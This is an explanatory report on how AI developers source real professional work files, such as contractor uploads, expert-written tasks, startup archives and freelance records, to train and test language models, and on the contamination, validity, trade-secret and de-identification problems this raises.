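# Real professional work as AI training data, and whether tests built from it measure capability

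## What is a professional work sample, and what can it be used for?

A professional work sample is the record of a task that someone did in a job: the request, the files that came with it and the finished product. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these records to train models to produce the memos, spreadsheets, slide decks and code that employers pay for. They also use the records to build tests, and treat a model's score as evidence of its economic usefulness, as OpenAI did in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). A test whose tasks come from paid occupations is an economic task evaluation. The same sample can't serve both purposes well, because a test shows how a model handles new work only if the model hasn't seen the tasks before.

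### The supplier memo

Suppose a manager at a food company asks an analyst for a two-page memo on whether to renew the contract with the company's packaging supplier. The manager attaches three emails and a spreadsheet listing two years of orders, with prices, due dates and arrival dates. In the first email, the supplier offers to renew at a 4 per cent higher price and says that 96 per cent of its deliveries arrived on time. In the second, the warehouse supervisor complains about late pallets. In the third, the company's lawyer points out that the contract renews automatically unless the company gives notice by 30 June. The analyst checks the delivery dates, finds that only 88 per cent of orders arrived on time, and recommends renewing for one year with a penalty for late deliveries.

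The manager's message is the request. The spreadsheet and the emails are the reference files, the documents given to whoever does the task. The memo is the deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues divide their tasks the same way, but research groups use different terms. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models for office work, uses "reference files" for a finished solution that only the grader sees, and "attachments" for documents like the spreadsheet and emails in the supplier example.

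A work sample contains what the analyst received and what the analyst handed over, but usually no record of the work in between, such as a discarded draft or a phone call to the warehouse. Developers who want to teach a model the process as well as the result need a log of a person or a model doing the task. Pan and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solve their tasks and kept the record of its actions, which averaged 18 steps.

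### Three uses of the same memo

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them. They report that a task like this can be used for supervised training, reinforcement learning or testing. The supplier memo could be used for any of the three.

In supervised training, the memo is text for the model to imitate. The developer feeds the model the request and the reference files, followed by the analyst's memo, one word or word fragment at a time. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the analyst's next word more probable. One good example per task is enough. Barber and Denain report that this makes the method practical where good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. However, the procedure does not check reasoning, so it raises the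 probability of "88 per cent" whether or not the model has calculated the figure from the delivery dates.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own memo. The developer places it in a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace with files and software, and gives it the manager's request. A grader, usually automated, scores the result, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. Training at scale takes many attempts, so the environment has to be easy to restart. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training on simulated professional workflows, describes workplaces that run locally and reset easily.

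The score usually comes from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for the supplier memo might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a course of action and gives a reason | 3 |
| Calculates the yearly cost at the new price correctly | 4 |
| Points out that the supplier's on-time figure disagrees with the spreadsheet | 4 |
| States the 30 June deadline for giving notice | 3 |
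| Keeps to two pages | 1 |

Real rubrics tend to be longer. Pan and colleagues' rubrics average about 15 items. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes a simulated company for training agents, groups its criteria into completeness, correctness, compliance with business rules, and format.

Pan and colleagues turn the points into a reward by dividing them by the maximum, and a model that produces no file gets zero. Suppose a model makes three attempts at the supplier memo. One earns 7 points because it contains a recommendation, the deadline and the right number of pages but no sound figures. Another earns 11 because it misses only the discrepancy in the delivery record. The last earns all 15. The rewards are 0.47, 0.73 and 1, with an average of 0.73. GRPO, the training method in their study, compares each attempt with the others at the same task, so it makes the behaviour behind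 the 15-point memo more likely and the behaviour behind the 7-point memo less likely. The 11-point memo has little effect because its reward is close to the average. If all three had earned the same score, the model would have learned nothing from them. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model gets right only some of the time.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* totals a rubric more strictly. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so the 11-point memo fails. Both totals can come from the same grading, with one used as a training reward and the other as a reported result, and a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell which it is. Separate criteria also show the developer which requirement the model missed, a use that *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) stresses. But they do not guarantee a good rubric. A memo could earn all 15 points above and still recommend something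 foolish, because the rubric requires a reason but does not check whether it is sound.

In this kind of training, the model never needs to be given the analyst's memo. The grader may use a finished solution, as in the study by Pan and colleagues, where another language model compared each attempt with the expert's solution and the rubric. The model being trained receives only a numerical score from that comparison.

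A test uses almost the same materials as training. The model receives the request and the reference files and writes a memo. Graders either score the memo against the rubric or compare it with the analyst's version and decide which is better. The score goes to people who want to know what the model can do, and nobody uses it to adjust the model's parameters. The same task, files and grader can be used for training or testing, so the buyer decides which. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. The founder of another said it would be "pretty hard" to tell which kind of training customers used its environments for.

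### Why training on a task spoils it as a test

Suppose a developer trains a model on the supplier memo, later tests it with the same request and files, and the model scores 15 points out of 15. The model may have learned to check a supplier's claims against the delivery dates, or it may have learned that the answer to this request is 88 per cent. The score fits both explanations equally well, but only the first gives any reason to trust the model with next year's contract, for which no analyst has yet written a memo.

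Reinforcement learning causes the same problem, though less obviously. After hundreds of scored attempts, the model may have learned which figures and phrases earn points on this one task, even though it has not read the analyst's memo.

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test material, or to something close to it, before or during the test. It can happen in several ways. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 tests of language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. They say that memorised fragments of an answer and closely related information can undermine a result.

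It is hard to say what counts as "something close to it." A developer who trains a model on five hundred other supplier memos is teaching it the trade, much as an employer would, but training it on the test memo with the company's name changed gives it the answer. Memos about other contracts with the same trap in the spreadsheet fall somewhere in between, and reasonable people could disagree about whether those count as practice or as a leak. That depends partly on what someone means to conclude from the score.

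The usual protection is a held-out set, a group of test tasks that their owner keeps private so that no developer can train on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed a testing programme that works this way. According to its *FAQs*, developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on data inside a closed environment. This is a stronger separation than developers commonly make between sets of training tasks. Pan and colleagues, for instance, used 3,000 tasks for imitation and a different 1,000 for reinforcement learning. Because their model trained on both sets, neither could serve as its test, so they tested it on tasks from other sources.

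A developer therefore has to choose whether to use a work sample for training or testing. Once a model has trained on the supplier memo, the memo is no longer a clean test item for that model or any later model built on it. Keeping test items secret slows their decline in usefulness but may not stop it. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to raise scores on one popular test, they end up selecting techniques that happen to suit it, even if no model trains on its items.

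### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even a completely private test can measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The "construct" is the quality behind the score that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or, in the supplier example, good judgement about contracts. Bean and colleagues break the reasoning into four successive steps, each of which can fail: naming an ability, picking a task to represent it, choosing how to score the task, and making a claim about the ability.

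*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments on people who work with AI, names two common ways a test can fail to measure an ability. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers too little of the ability. For example, a test of business analysis made up of fifty contract renewals would leave out forecasting sales and working out why costs rose. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. If graders prefer long, attractively formatted memos, a model can rise in the ranking without getting better at reading a delivery record.

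Only 53.4 per cent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their test measured what it was meant to. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report test results as though they were capabilities, for example by calling a good score on a set of mathematics problems "mathematical reasoning".

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets out conditions for software tests that also apply to memos. A passing score supports a claim about capability only if the tasks match the work in question, the model had no access to the solution before or during the test, and the grader rejects wrong answers. A held-out set helps only with the second condition.

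### This task, tasks of this kind, this job

How much evidence a score needs depends on the claim it supports. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows its method from psychological testing, says evaluators should state that claim before they judge the test. A score on a work sample could support the claim that the model can do this task, that it can do tasks of this kind, or that it can do this job. These claims correspond roughly to steps in a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains for the testing of doctors and nurses. Kane's steps go from a performance to a score, from the score to the whole range of tasks the test is meant to cover, and from there to real life.

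The most modest claim is that the model can do this task, but a single good memo does not establish it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Testing reliability requires repeated attempts and a grader who can tell a good memo from a bad one. A single failure is also inconclusive, because a model may have the ability and not show it on a given run. Contamination does little to weaken the claim that the model can do this task, because a model that has memorised the supplier memo can still produce it.

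Contamination weakens the claim that the model can do tasks of this kind. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only some of those questions. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 memo tasks. If those 100 are a random draw from all such tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number, here 0.49 divided by 10, or about 5 percentage points. The model's success rate on memos in general plausibly lies between 50 and 70 per cent. A clear difference between two models on the 100 tasks may therefore not be clear evidence that they differ on memos in general.

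That calculation assumes that the tasks were drawn at random and that the model has not seen them before, and either assumption could be wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the tests they reviewed took at least some items from whatever was readily available. They give the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on those questions would not predict success with larger numbers. A collection of memos has the same weakness if contributors submit only the cases with tidy spreadsheets.

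The broadest claim is that the model can do this job. The analyst at the food company also notices that a contract is about to expire before anyone asks, knows which supervisor exaggerates, and has to defend the recommendation in a meeting. None of that is in the request, the reference files or the memo. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own test, saying that most jobs are more than a list of tasks that can be written down. Adding more memo tasks, however carefully sampled, would not close this gap. That requires evidence from workplaces, such as whether models that score higher also do better when companies give them live contracts to review. Kane's framework adds a further step, from performance to a decision. Even a model that handled renewals as well as the analyst might be the wrong choice for a company that a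 single missed deadline would seriously harm.

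## Where do AI developers get real professional work?

A memo like the one about the packaging supplier normally stays on the employer's computers, where AI developers can't read it. Developers get such material from four sources. These are files that contractors upload from their own jobs, new tasks that experts write based on their experience, archives that companies sell, and freelance marketplaces' records of jobs that clients posted and paid for. Much of the trade goes through data suppliers, firms that recruit experts or buy company records and sell the resulting data to developers.

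### Files from past and current jobs

WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a data supplier, were asking contractors to upload work from past or current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors submit the original request and the deliverable after removing confidential details with a tool OpenAI provides. Storyboard18 reports that the uploads can include Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories. A company presentation specifies the files themselves, not summaries.

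A summary of the supplier memo would record that the analyst recommended a one-year renewal. The memo itself also shows how the analyst laid out the delivery figures and fitted the argument into two pages, which a grader may want to mark. The manager's request is just as important, because without it nobody can give a model the same task. The model may also need the data behind the memo. It can't work out that 88 per cent of orders arrived on time without the orders spreadsheet, and a contractor who left the company three years ago may not have kept it. Someone would then have to reconstruct the spreadsheet, which would make the task partly invented.

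OpenAI wants to use the files to train and evaluate its models, according to Outlook Business. In an evaluation, graders can compare the model's work with the contractor's file, which serves as a human baseline. That baseline depends on which files contractors choose to send. A contractor with ten old memos will probably upload the best one, or the one with the least to redact, and neither is likely to be typical.

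In June 2026, Google emailed some developers of popular Android apps, who may own their work outright, and offered to pay for the code behind their apps and for their archived projects. Google wrote about improving developer tools in the email and mentioned AI products only on a linked page, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Nobody outside the pilot knows the price. The offer is non-exclusive, so a developer could sell the same code again. One buyer might then train a model on it while another builds a test from it, with neither aware of the other's use.

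Buyers also want material that nobody meant to publish. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a journalist describes being approached by a "data procurement worker". A reporter's notes can show how an assignment became an article, and most of that process doesn't appear in the article.

### New tasks written by experts

Data suppliers also pay experts to write new tasks modelled on work the experts have done, without asking them to hand over any files. For example, an analyst who once handled packaging contracts could invent a food company, make up two years of orders, put a false on-time figure in the packaging supplier's email, and write the memo and rubric to match. OpenAI also drew on experienced professionals for GDPval.

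Palazzolo reports in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that suppliers produce training data by hiring experts in fields such as medicine, law and software engineering, and by building imitations of programs like Salesforce and Excel. Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers, counts OpenAI and Nvidia among its customers and says it has more than 300,000 experts in its network. SiliconANGLE (2025) explains that Mercor might fill an order for Python code by recruiting people who have contributed to open-source Python applications. Mercor also looks at candidates' work histories and Google Scholar citations.

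Pay for this work is better documented than the prices paid for old files. All Global News' *AI Data Access* reports that Mercor pays professionals up to $200 an hour to fill in forms and write reports for AI training, and that it pays contractors more than $1.5 million a day in total. At the top rate, $1.5 million covers 7,500 hours of work a day, which is less than an hour for each of Mercor's tens of thousands of contractors. Most of them must therefore work only occasionally or earn much less than $200 an hour.

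Having an expert write a task from scratch gives the developer control. The expert knows the right answer, can make the task as hard as the developer wants, and can produce ten versions with different numbers. But the expert also chooses the files that come with the task, and tends to include the ones it needs and perhaps one deliberate trap. A model trained on hundreds of these tasks might learn to look for the trap. Files from real work may contain no trap, or the important document may be missing.

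It is also hard to separate an expert's knowledge from an employer's property. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. Yet TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a Mercor advertisement for a startup's chief technology officer or co-founder who could authorise access to a large codebase in use. Mercor wanted the code for AI evaluations, or potentially for training, and said a few technology chiefs had accepted. The advertisement is unusually direct evidence that a supplier may buy material before anyone has decided whether to use it for evaluation or training.

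### Archives of closed companies

When a startup closes, it leaves behind code, chat messages, emails and shared documents. Until recently, founders switched off the servers and this material lost its value. In April 2026 SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, launched Asset Hub, a platform where they can sell this material and anything else they still own. SimpleClosure names AI developers among the most active buyers. It advises founders to sell early, because the assets are worth most while the company still operates and its staff can answer questions.

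MIT Technology Review found that Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, said that 47 per cent of the company's deals now include a sale of code or data. SimpleClosure expects to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Ten million dollars across 150 deals would average about $67,000 each, or less if many more sales close before then. The money typically goes to senior creditors and investors, not to the employees who wrote the messages. A rival, Sunset, also has a fast-growing data resale business.

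Suppliers approach operating companies as well as failed ones. Warmly, a startup that makes AI agents, announced in late June 2026 that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, Mercor emailed Warmly's chief executive, offering to buy or license its Slack messages, GitHub records, project-management data, Google Drive files and meeting transcripts. Other data companies followed, and Warmly refused them all, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Brokers also pitch to companies with no plans to close or sell, according to a WIRED investigation covered in Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

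The known sums vary widely:

| Seller | Material | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keelan Miskell's crypto startup | Codebase | About $25,000 | Sold through SimpleClosure |
| The same startup | Workspace data from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | Probably about $15,000 | Payment pending in October 2026 |
| Warmly | Chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 | Warmly refused |
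| Companies approached by brokers | Documents, emails, Slack messages, tickets and sometimes call transcripts | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Brokers' pitches |

The largest figures in the table are offers and sales pitches, and brokers have good reason to quote high prices. One email mentioned the possibility of $2 million. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing Forbes, reports that completed sales reach hundreds of thousands of dollars at the top of the market. Google's $10 million bid for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines is far larger.

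The market is growing quickly. Protege, which helps companies judge whether their internal data is fit to sell, handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, 财联社 reports. SpaceX has informally discussed buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

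Many of the records go into reinforcement-learning environments, which people in the industry call gyms. Surge AI, another data supplier, buys company data to build them. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on environments, according to TechSpot, and investors value some environment startups at about $1 billion, according to Futurism. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). One company can therefore collect the work, hire the experts and build the simulated workplace.

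### What buyers hope to find in an archive

The Chinese article on Warmly gives a good example of why old chat logs are attractive. An employee opens an IT ticket because they can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss possible causes on Slack. An email records the solution, and GitHub records the code change.

A developer could turn those four records into a work sample. The ticket is the request, the code before the repair is the main reference file, and the code change is the deliverable. The Slack discussion records the steps in between, including the first two wrong guesses, which an ordinary work sample would leave out. A developer could use that discussion to teach a model how to investigate a fault. The developer could also give the model only the ticket and the old code, and test whether the model's repair works.

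Archives also contain clutter. The food company's shared drive might hold three versions of the orders spreadsheet, one of them out of date, and a long email thread about a different supplier. The analyst has to work out which file to trust before doing any analysis. Task writers can add clutter on purpose, but they will find it hard to invent the particular mess that a company accumulates over several years.

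Nick Heiner, who leads Surge AI's work on environments, told MIT Technology Review that varied, in-depth Slack conversations from one company can be more valuable than all the chats, emails and calendars of another. That fits SimpleClosure's advice to sell while staff are still around. Without staff to ask, an outsider who reads "let's go with the second option" may never find out what the second option was.

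This case for archives is plausible, but it comes mostly from people who buy or sell them. MIT Technology Review observed in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives. In pitches that WIRED reviewed, brokers say that developers have exhausted public data and are spending more than $45 billion on private data. Even if both claims are true, they show only that developers want new data, not that a real Slack history trains a better model than an invented one.

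A developer could compare the two sources by training one copy of a model on tasks from company archives and another on the same number of expert-written tasks, with the same computing budget for each. It would then test both copies on private tasks from companies that supplied neither set. If the copy trained on archive tasks did better, their clutter and context would probably be worth paying for. Developers may have run such experiments privately, since they have good reason to want the answer before spending this much. But outsiders can't check the results, and the wide range of prices suggests that buyers and sellers haven't settled the question either.

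Archives also have a bias that expert-written tasks can avoid, because companies that close are not a random sample of employers. Many of those selling through Asset Hub are young technology firms, whose records contain plenty of software bugs and investor updates but probably very little about running a hospital ward. Nobody has marked which decisions in these records were good. A memo may be realistic and still give bad advice, so a developer needs someone to judge it before training a model to imitate it.

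### Freelance marketplaces

Records from freelance marketplaces already resemble work samples in structure. A client posts a request, attaches files and agrees on a price with a freelancer. The freelancer delivers the product, and the client accepts it or asks for changes. OpenAI built SWE-Lancer, a 2025 test of coding ability, from more than 1,400 software jobs posted on the marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total.

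The price a client and a freelancer agree on is a better guide to a task's economic value than a guess about what it would cost. But it doesn't measure quality, because a client in a hurry may accept a mediocre report. Clients also tend to hire freelancers for jobs they can describe to a stranger in a few paragraphs. A decision about a packaging contract would probably stay inside the company, because it depends on knowing the supplier and the warehouse supervisor.

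### When the human work comes from a chatbot

Developers pay people for this material to learn what people would do, but some of those people have been passing off a chatbot's work as their own. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

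It is difficult to confirm that a contractor used AI. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, but a careful contractor can avoid all three by editing the text and waiting before submitting. The dismissals therefore prove that the problem exists but don't show how common it is.

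The projects Cox describes involve rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, and the article doesn't show that AI-made work has entered a human baseline. But the same supplier also recruits experts for other kinds of work, and the temptation to use AI is at least as strong when the job is to write a long report.

Economic task evaluations often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's deliverable to the human's. Chatbot-written work in the human baseline can distort this figure. Suppose there are no ties, and graders prefer the model's memo in 40 per cent of comparisons with memos that people wrote unaided. If 20 of the 100 baseline memos actually came from a chatbot about as good as the model, graders should prefer the model's memo in about 10 of those 20 comparisons and 32 (40 per cent) of the other 80, for a win rate of about 42 per cent. If all 100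 came from the chatbot, the win rate would be about 50 per cent, and the model would seem to match professionals even though it had been compared only with another chatbot.

A strong model would instead score too low. One that beat unaided people in 70 per cent of comparisons would score only 66 per cent against the same mixed baseline. The tested model would score higher than in these examples if the chatbot were weaker, and could score lower if an expert had improved the chatbot's draft.

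Old files have an advantage over recent ones because ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, cannot have written a memo that an analyst finished in 2019. Employees whose work is in a startup archive from 2026 may have used AI every day with their employer's approval. If so, their work is still authentic, but it shows what professionals do with AI and can't serve as a baseline for what they do alone. A developer needs to say whether it is comparing its model with professionals working alone or with professionals using AI.

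### How the channels compare

The entries below on realism and consent are judgements based on the evidence above. The last column is inference except where it names a source.

| Channel | Realism | Consent | Likelihood that the same material serves training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files from contractors' jobs | High, although reference files may be missing and people choose what to send | The contractor agrees; the employer or client may not have | High. Outlook Business reports both purposes for the collection, but not for any single file |
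| New tasks written by experts | Moderate, because the writer decides what the folder contains | The expert agrees; details from a former employer can still slip in | Moderate. One expert could write close variants for both purposes |
| Company archives | High, including clutter and intermediate steps, but tilted towards technology startups | The company agrees; its staff and customers may not have | High for code, which TechCrunch reports Mercor sought for evaluations or potentially training; uncertain for messages and email |
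| Freelance marketplaces | High for small, self-contained jobs | Depends on the marketplace's terms and the client's contract | Moderate. A client or freelancer may also publish or resell the work |

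## Who may hand over work files, and does redaction protect anyone?

The analyst who wrote the memo about the packaging contract could upload it in a few minutes, but can consent only for themselves. The food company, the packaging supplier and the people named in the emails also have claims, and none of them has agreed.

### Who has a claim on the memo

Under US copyright law, an employer is the legal author of what its employees write as part of their jobs, so the memo belongs to the food company. A freelancer usually keeps the copyright unless a written contract gives it to the client, as many consulting contracts do. Copyright covers the wording and layout but not the facts, so anyone without a duty of secrecy may repeat that 88 per cent of deliveries arrived on time.

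Employment contracts often impose that duty, and it can last long after the employee leaves. A consultant who wrote the memo for the food company would normally owe the client the same secrecy. The packaging supplier also has an interest in secrecy, because rivals and other customers would like to know that it asked for 4 per cent more. If the supply contract requires both sides to keep prices confidential, the food company can't waive that promise on the supplier's behalf.

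The attached email about the 30 June deadline is legal advice, which a company can usually keep out of a lawsuit, but the company may lose that protection if it shows the email to outsiders. In another, the warehouse supervisor complained to one manager about late pallets. In the United States, the supervisor probably has little control over whether the company passes that complaint to a model developer.

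Mercor's Brendan Foody argues that what employees know is theirs, which is largely true in law for general skill. The analyst may check another company's delivery dates in the same way, or teach a model to do it. But the argument doesn't cover the orders spreadsheet or everything the analyst remembers, since a confidential price can still be a trade secret even if the analyst only remembers it and kept no record.

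### A trade-secret claim, element by element

If the food company discovers the upload and sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US federal law, it must first show that the memo contains a trade secret it owns, related to a product or service sold across state or national borders. The company must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because outsiders don't know it and can't easily work it out.

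The food company would have a stronger trade secret claim if it protected the file with passwords and confidentiality agreements than if it kept it on a shared drive that every temporary worker could open. The current price probably qualifies as a trade secret, since a rival packaging firm could use it to undercut the offer, but a price from 2019 may have lost its value. The two-page layout and the idea of a penalty for late deliveries almost certainly don't qualify.

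Next, the company must show misappropriation, which includes disclosing a secret without consent in breach of a duty to protect it. The analyst received the orders and emails properly, so the case against the analyst would rest mainly on the upload. The company would have to prove that the analyst knew, or had reason to know, of the duty, which a signed confidentiality agreement makes easy to show. The company wouldn't have to prove that the analyst meant harm.

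The developer that receives the file is liable only if the food company shows that the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who was breaking a duty of secrecy or had obtained it improperly. The Act also counts inducing someone to break such a duty as an improper way to get a secret. A developer that asks large numbers of contractors for files from past jobs should expect that many of them signed confidentiality agreements.

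Both sides can use an instruction to remove confidential details as evidence. The developer can say it sincerely tried to avoid receiving secrets. The food company can reply that the developer expected the files to contain secrets and relied on strangers to find and remove them. The developer's position gets worse once the food company complains in writing, because the developer can no longer say it believed the file was clean.

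Apple is trying to hold OpenAI itself responsible for taking trade secrets, though its claims concern employees rather than contractors. In August 2026, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level". A food company suing over uploaded memos would want to make a similar argument, blaming the collection programme as well as the careless analyst.

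If the food company wins, a court can order the developer to stop using the secret and to pay damages based on the company's loss or the developer's unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that sum. But the company can sue only if it learns about the upload, and developers rarely publish their training files. Removing whatever a trained model has learned from the memo is also much harder than deleting the memo from a server.

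### Leaving the scrubbing to contractors

The claim fails at the first step if a contractor removes everything secret. OpenAI's programme depends on contractors doing this. It gives them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for the job, according to Outlook Business. Lawyers object that the programme relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential, Storyboard18 reports. An intellectual property lawyer said OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk", according to *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

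The lawyers have a point, because confidential information often looks like ordinary text. Software can recognise a telephone number by its format, but nothing about "4 per cent" marks it as confidential. The contractor has to know that the packaging supplier never announced its new price and that the contract protects it. An analyst who left three years ago may never have read the contract. Contractors who want to be paid also have a reason not to delete so much that the file becomes useless.

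There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. The contractor knows the file better than a reviewer who has never worked at the food company. If OpenAI's own staff did the redacting, they would first have to receive the confidential version, which is what the employer wants to prevent. Asking the employer for permission would avoid the problem, but many employers would refuse.

### What the redacted memo still reveals

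Suppose the analyst deletes every name. The memo now recommends that a food manufacturer renew its packaging contract for one year at a price 4 per cent higher, with a penalty for late deliveries. It still gives the yearly cost and the 30 June deadline.

In a hypothetical country with 3,000 food manufacturers, if one in ten spends about that much on packaging, 300 remain. If one in twelve of those has a contract with a notice deadline in June, 25 remain. If one in ten of those had a supplier that delivered late that year, two or three remain. These proportions are invented, and multiplying them assumes the details are unrelated, but the example shows how quickly ordinary facts can reduce the number of possible companies.

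A salesperson at a rival packaging firm might already know the information needed for this search, which a stranger would struggle to get. Competitors are therefore the people best able to recognise the memo, and they also have the most to gain from reading it.

A data supplier may already hold the analyst's CV, which lists every company the analyst has worked for. If only one of them makes food, the supplier can identify it from the memo without searching, even if its name has been deleted.

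The analyst could disguise more by changing the price, the deadline and the industry, but that would partly mean inventing a new task, because the orders spreadsheet and the emails would have to change to match. Otherwise, the yearly cost would no longer add up.

### How often de-identification fails

De-identification means removing or replacing details that point to a person or organisation. Some of the most careful measurements of it come from medicine, where researchers have long needed to share patient records. In 2025, the software company John Snow Labs compared automatic systems on 48 clinical documents in which medical experts had marked the identifying details. It scored the systems by F1, which combines the share of those details a system finds with the share of its removals that are correct.

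In John Snow Labs' test, its own product scored 96 per cent, Microsoft Azure's 91, Amazon's 83 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 79. John Snow Labs sells the product it was testing, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Even a program that caught 99 per cent of names would miss a million of them in an archive of 100 million emails containing one name each.

Removing every name may not be enough, because an unusual combination of symptoms and habits can still identify a patient. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who already knew a few harmless facts about someone could learn more from redacted text. It found that Azure's redaction tool failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions built around patient cases.

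Language models make this kind of detective work easier. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, including 125 scientists, described their use of AI. In a 2026 study of 24 of the interviews with scientists, Tianshi Li used widely available models with web search to link six of the 24 interviews to specific scientific works. In some cases, this identified the interviewee.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to match anonymous profiles. One experiment linked users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to their LinkedIn profiles. At best, the system correctly identified 68 per cent of the people, and nine in ten of its proposed matches were right. The best method without a language model identified almost nobody.

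These rates don't apply directly to the packaging memo, because scientists and Hacker News users write in public and most analysts leave less material to match against. But a company archive contains years of messages by the same people, which gives an attacker much more text to analyze than one memo.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest public test of these questions began when Spirit Airlines filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in August 2025. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026 and auctioned its internal records on 14 August. Google won with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor came second with $7.5 million. In September, Micro1, another AI startup, offered $12.5 million (Shao, 2026, *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*), but the court eventually approved Google's purchase at its original price.

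PPC Land (2026) reviewed the sale agreement and its list of assets. The archive held 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts and 500 million records from the company's chat system, Microsoft Teams. It also contained about 30 million lines of code, board presentations, litigation files and successive drafts of contracts. The personnel records went back to 1986 and covered 175,658 people, so $10 million works out to about $57 per person.

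Spirit withheld its 97.5 million customer profiles, loyalty-scheme records and about 31 million call recordings. The remaining records included revenue data covering 190 million bookings, which the airline industry calls passenger name records. Spirit and Google declared that the sale excluded personal data, then agreed on a process for removing it from the files.

Under the original agreement, Spirit would send the files to an outside firm for de-identification before Google received them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Spirit Airlines data* that Google could choose the firm and would pay it. Google could also comment on the process, and had to be reasonably satisfied with the result. Constantin calls this standard commercial drafting, but it is much less independent than an independent audit.

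The firm also had to preserve "referential integrity", which means keeping records about the same person or event linked. For example, it could replace a flight attendant's name with the same code in every email, rota and expense claim. The links let a developer follow a problem from the first complaint to the repair, but they also mean that an identifying remark in one email could reveal who wrote all the others.

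The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, objected in August. It argued that the sale documents were mainly about protecting customers, while the records were mainly about employees. Gizmodo reports that the union's lawyer said the California privacy standard in the agreement "was built for customers". That is only partly right, because California's law has covered employees who live in the state since 2023, but many of Spirit's workers lived elsewhere.

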